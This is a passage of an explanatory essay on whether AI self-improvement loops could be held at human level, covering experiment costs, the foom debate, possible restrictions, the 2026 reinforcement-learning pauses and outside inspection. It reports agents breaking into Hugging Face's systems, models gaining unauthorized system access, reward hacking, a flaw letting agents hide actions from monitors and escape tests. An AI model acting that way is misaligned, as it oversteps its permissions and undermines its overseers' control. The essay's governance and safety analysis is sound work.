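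This would fix an important weakness of rubrics. A judge may like a design for a new material that breaks when built, whereas a strength test would reveal the failure. But a measurement is useful only to the extent that it reflects the goal. A tutor rewarded for exam results might teach students to recognize common questions without understanding the subject. The user's feedback is meant to catch such cases, which puts a human judge back in the loop at a slower pace.

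Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to develop AI that learns from experience. The company could test the proposal more directly in a field without a fast simulator than in games, where AlphaGo Zero and MuZero have already shown that learning from experience can work.

### How long would millions of experiments take?

AlphaGo Zero's shorter training run used 4.9 million games in about three days, or roughly 19 games per second. A laboratory that ran 1,000 one-day experiments at a time would need 4,900 days, or more than 13 years, to complete as many trials. If each experiment took a month, the same number would take about 400 years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world tests, such as drug trials, take time, and suggest that these delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

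The comparison assumes that research would need as many trials as Go and that each trial would take a full day. It could be wrong in three ways.

One way to get feedback faster is to simulate an experiment or run a smaller version of it. The automated alignment researchers trained each model for about 30 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 processors could run 4.9 million experiments in 102 days. Small experiments help only if their results hold at larger scale. The agents' corrections for known faults worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but Anthropic's earlier result on weak supervision did not transfer cleanly to its full-sized models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also warn that some faults may appear only when a model works for days. If so, research on correcting them could advance more slowly than research on making models more capable, where feedback is easier to get. Outside computing, a simulator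 contains only what people already know or have measured, so it can mislead researchers where a discovery would be most valuable.

Another approach is to learn more from each trial. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, while a language model begins with much of the published literature. Human scientists also make discoveries with far fewer than 4.9 million experiments. An experiment can supply more information than a win or a loss because its records may show which part failed and why. In the alignment study, about 150 attempts per fault were enough to find useful methods.

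Current models do not always use such information well, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they could write down lessons after each game. This shows that a record of experience is not enough if the model cannot draw useful lessons from it. The test does not show what training on those games would have achieved, because the models' weights stayed fixed.

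The remaining option is to predict results and run only the most promising experiments. In 2025, Wen and colleagues gave language models pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on a benchmark. A model trained on past results and able to look up related papers chose correctly 77% of the time, while leading models without that training did no better than chance. On pairs of ideas about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%.

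Even a moderately accurate forecaster could save a lot of work. Suppose one idea in ten succeeds, and a forecaster approves 77% of the good ideas and 23% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 ideas, it would approve 77 good and 207 bad, so the laboratory would run about four experiments for each success instead of ten. If the number of successes were what mattered, that would shorten 13 years to about 5.

However, training can exploit a forecaster's errors as it can any other judge's, so the laboratory has to keep running real experiments to correct the forecaster. MuZero succeeded with learned predictions because millions of real games, each easy to run, kept supplying actual results. A forecaster of research has to learn from the much smaller number of completed experiments, and it will have the fewest examples for the ideas that differ most from earlier work.

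## Could AI be held at human level if these loops work?

A hold at human level would mean that developers stop making AI more capable for a time, while researchers learn how to make stronger systems safe. They could go on using the AI they already have, including for that research. The training loops threaten this plan if four premises are true:

1. Extra computation makes a human-level model's output better than human.
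2. Some signal picks out the better output.
3. Training a model of the same size on that output retains the gain.
4. The developer can repeat the steps.

A model near human level needs only a small improvement to pass it. Suppose a model and a skilled person each have a 30% chance of solving any problem of a certain kind in one attempt. With ten independent attempts and a verifier, the model solves 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The person could also try ten times, but copies of the model can make all ten attempts at once.

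The premises have to be true of the same task, and the evidence differs a lot between tasks:

| Premise | Go | Mathematics and code with reliable checks | Writing and advice | Choosing and judging research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than human with extra computation | Yes | Yes on some problems | Not shown | Not shown |
| A signal that picks out better output | The rules | Proof checkers; tests are weaker | Judges, which training can exploit | Slow and often unreliable |
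| Training retains the gain | In part; the best play still needs search | Yes up to the level of strong students, unclear beyond | Yes for short stories | The average idea improved, the best ones did not |
| The steps repeat | Yes, until the network levels off | For many rounds, often with shrinking gains | Yes, while people supplied new criteria | Not shown |

The first two premises are enough to put a system above human level as long as someone pays for the extra computation. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was far stronger with search than without it. But if the other two premises fail, the system's lead over people is limited by how much computation its users can afford.

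### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky used the program as evidence in a long-running dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialized components from many companies.

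Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo Zero had played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. A single laboratory had built it, with a simpler design than its predecessors had. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no serious challenge to professionals to playing far better than them, although no program had redesigned itself. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, which makes self-play possible.

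Yudkowsky later argued in "AGI Ruin", an essay published by his research institute, MIRI, that neither human ability nor human learning speed would limit general AI. He based this on AlphaZero, which did not struggle to pass human ability at Go, though someone might have expected it to because it would have nobody better to learn from.

Hanson replied to the 2017 essay that computers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He thought a narrow success was weak evidence of how quickly a broad system could improve, because software with broad abilities usually combines many tools in complicated ways. In an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he had compared the range of a human-level general AI to that of a nation, whose economy grows through many small improvements even though a single invention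 can transform one company's product.

Later evidence supports part of each view. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, whereas a single reasoning model handles mathematics, programming and much else, and is trained in a similar way for all of them. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the loops have helped most where a program can check the work, so success in one kind of task has been a poor guide to success in others, as Hanson warned.

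Their dispute was about how fast one system could pull ahead, but whether AI can be held at human level does not depend on that speed. The important point is that nothing about human level would make a loop stop there by itself, though this does not mean developers can't stop it.

### Is there a soft cap near human ability?

Some people expect progress to slow near human level even if nobody intervenes. One online commenter called this a soft cap and argued that copying a skill is much easier than discovering one. Many 12-year-olds can learn calculus, though inventing it took exceptional mathematicians. Human text also condenses what people have learned from the world over centuries. A model that has absorbed it has to investigate the world itself to go further, which is slower and costs more. The commenter accepted that large numbers of AI researchers might eventually get far past human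 ability, but thought the cap would rule out a sudden leap.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a model could surpass the people it learned from. To predict what people write, a model has to learn what causes them to write it. A good enough model could then predict what an imaginary person with far greater insight would do. This might produce better ideas, but the model would still need a way to check whether they were right.

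Self-play is a stronger answer because it can discover new things. AlphaGo Zero found Go variations that nobody had known, because the rules of Go determine which moves are good and a program can apply them as often as needed. A program can check mathematical proofs in the same way. A new drug is different, since reasoning from existing text can't replace a trial that nobody has run. The soft cap is therefore plausible where discovery needs new measurements, and less so where it mostly needs computation.

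Even where the cap is real, it would not hold AI at human level. It would slow progress without stopping it. It would also apply to humanity's knowledge as a whole, so a model that had copied the best specialists in every field would already know more than any one person.

### Human level is not one line

MIRI's *The Problem* advises against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI, and expects weaker systems to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". The loops make such a mix more likely because they improve some skills much faster than others. A system could prove theorems that specialists can't and still give up on a promising research idea after one weak result, as the agents described earlier did.

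Whether a hold would still serve its purpose with such a system depends on which part of that purpose we consider. The system could be very useful as a research assistant, and people could supply the judgement it lacks. Agents have already found corrections for known faults in language models when people chose the problem and a program scored the results.

The other part is keeping AI within people's ability to control it. Uneven abilities make this harder because some checkable skills are dangerous. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so a program can score it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI does not say how much of this skill came from reinforcement learning. A model with such skills could do serious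 damage even if it were still a mediocre scientist.

Developers might therefore set separate limits for different skills, for example by allowing superhuman theorem proving but not superhuman hacking. But training one skill can also improve others. Absolute Zero practised only on small programs and became much better at mathematics, and a model that learns to find faults in programs to repair them also learns much of what an attacker needs.

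### What a hold would have to restrict

Limiting the number of parameters is simple, but it leaves the loops free. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, improved greatly while its network stayed the same size. Each of the other restrictions also has a gap:

| Restriction | What it would stop | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on parameters | Larger networks | Every loop that runs at a fixed size |
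| A limit on reinforcement learning | Loops like that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Imitation of the model's own best outputs, as in expert iteration |
| A limit on training with self-generated data | Self-play, expert iteration and distillation from the model's own output | Extra computation when people use the model |
| A limit on computation per task | Large searches and thousands of attempts | Users who divide one task into many |
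| A limit on tested abilities | Any gain that the tests detect | Gains that the tests miss |

Stopping the loops would require both the second and the third restriction, because a developer that could not use reinforcement learning could still train the model on its own correct solutions, as STaR did.

A complete ban would set back some safety work, because developers also use reinforcement learning to make models honest and to stop them from cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that alignment training of this kind can substantially reduce reward hacking. A workable rule would have to allow such training, and someone would have to decide whether a given run made the model safer or more capable, although many runs do both.

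Amplification would also still work on a model with frozen weights. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn that rules aimed at models don't cover improvements that come from extra computation or better software around a model. They cite a 4-billion-parameter model that performed as well as larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, once it combined many of its own attempts. Such methods cost little compared with training a large model, and they spread freely once published. Keeping AI at human level would therefore require freezing models somewhat below it, to leave room for the capability users can add.

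In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would be above human level and could rise as safety methods improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for setting them.

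Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity suits pretraining, which aims to predict text, but it might not reflect what the loops add. AlphaGo Zero's self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves than the network trained on human games, but the self-play program easily beat the human-trained one. A language model could likewise become much better at solving problems without predicting human text any better.

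Other proposals would limit the use of AI to build better AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The effect on a training loop would depend on what counts as a new model. If every round required a 60-day wait, the 200 rounds of Self-Guided Self-Play would take about 33 years. If the rule covered only large improvements, a developer could run many small rounds without waiting.

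### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 showed that companies can stop reinforcement learning while other work continues. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had gained access to real systems without permission. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring a model trains on, as one cause of these incidents.

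| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Some other research |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some stayed paused longer | Other reinforcement learning |
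| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Tests in which agents tried to escape |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company went through its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. In February, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking in a training run, discarded three days of reinforcement learning and continued from an earlier saved copy. So a company can tell these runs apart from its other work, stop them and undo them.

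The pauses are much weaker evidence that a hold would last. The companies paused by choice, and nobody could have forced them to stay paused. The summer and September pauses were meant to make training secure enough to resume, and capability could grow afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither company was stopping. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that it withdrew this commitment in February.

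Anthropic's November delay shows how little a pause may achieve if it covers only one kind of training. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a model from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggesting that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues.

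The same model predicts that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every small improvement. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland prefers to limit the computation companies use for AI research. Such a limit would affect every kind of loop, since each round needs computation for both attempts and training. More efficient methods would gradually weaken it.

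### What could an outside inspector observe?

An inspector could easily count a model's parameters, but would find it harder to tell from outside whether a loop is running. Most of the work in a loop can consist of generating attempts, which looks much like answering customers' questions to someone who sees only a data centre's power use.

An inspector with access to a model's weights could record a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the weight file and changes if any parameter changes. If the fingerprint still matched a year later, the inspector would know that nobody had trained that copy, but the company could have trained copies it had not declared. If the fingerprint had changed, the inspector could not tell from the fingerprint alone whether the company had corrected a safety fault or run another round of reinforcement learning.

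The inspector would need the training records to distinguish these cases, including the problems, the rewards and the source of the data. Amodei has proposed a legal requirement that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Lifland supports the proposal. This would help a great deal, but the companies' own staff have missed important facts about their training. Anthropic discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid. When it froze changes to its environments for about a month in spring 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

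Outsiders have had similar difficulties. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

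An inspector could instead test what the model can do, which would catch improvements from any source. But the result depends on how much computation the test allows. A model that fails a task in one attempt may succeed in 1,000, and an inspector may not be able to run as many attempts as a determined user. Comparing companies would also require common measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

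In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of progress. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop them.

### The case for and against a stable hold

The best argument for a hold is that someone has to choose to run these loops. A finished model's weights do not change during use unless its developer built it to keep learning. A loop at the frontier needs many chips, a large supply of suitable problems and a reliable way to score the answers. A company knows which of its projects meet these requirements, and in 2026 two companies switched off such projects within weeks of finding a problem. A hold would have the most time to work in areas where answers are hard to check, because the loops have not taken models past human level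 there. Those are also the areas where human judgement still matters most. The hold would not need to be exact, because it could still give alignment researchers what they need if a model became superhuman at proving theorems but stayed controllable.

Holding AI at human level would require everyone who could run a loop to refrain for as long as the safety research takes. Lifland expects that research to take many years, while the reinforcement-learning pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, so a company or country that stopped alone could lose its lead within a year. Loops also need less computation as researchers publish their methods. NanoProof, for example, used only a tiny fraction of AlphaProof's computation, though it is a much weaker prover. The longer a hold lasts, the more developers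 will be able to continue training a human-level model themselves, especially if anyone has released the weights of one.

The second argument is stronger against a hold that relies on model size or the restraint of a few companies than against one that governments enforce. Governments could enforce a hold even if AI had no natural stopping point at human level, but they would need an agreement that covers training with self-generated data as well as larger networks, and inspectors who can detect violations.
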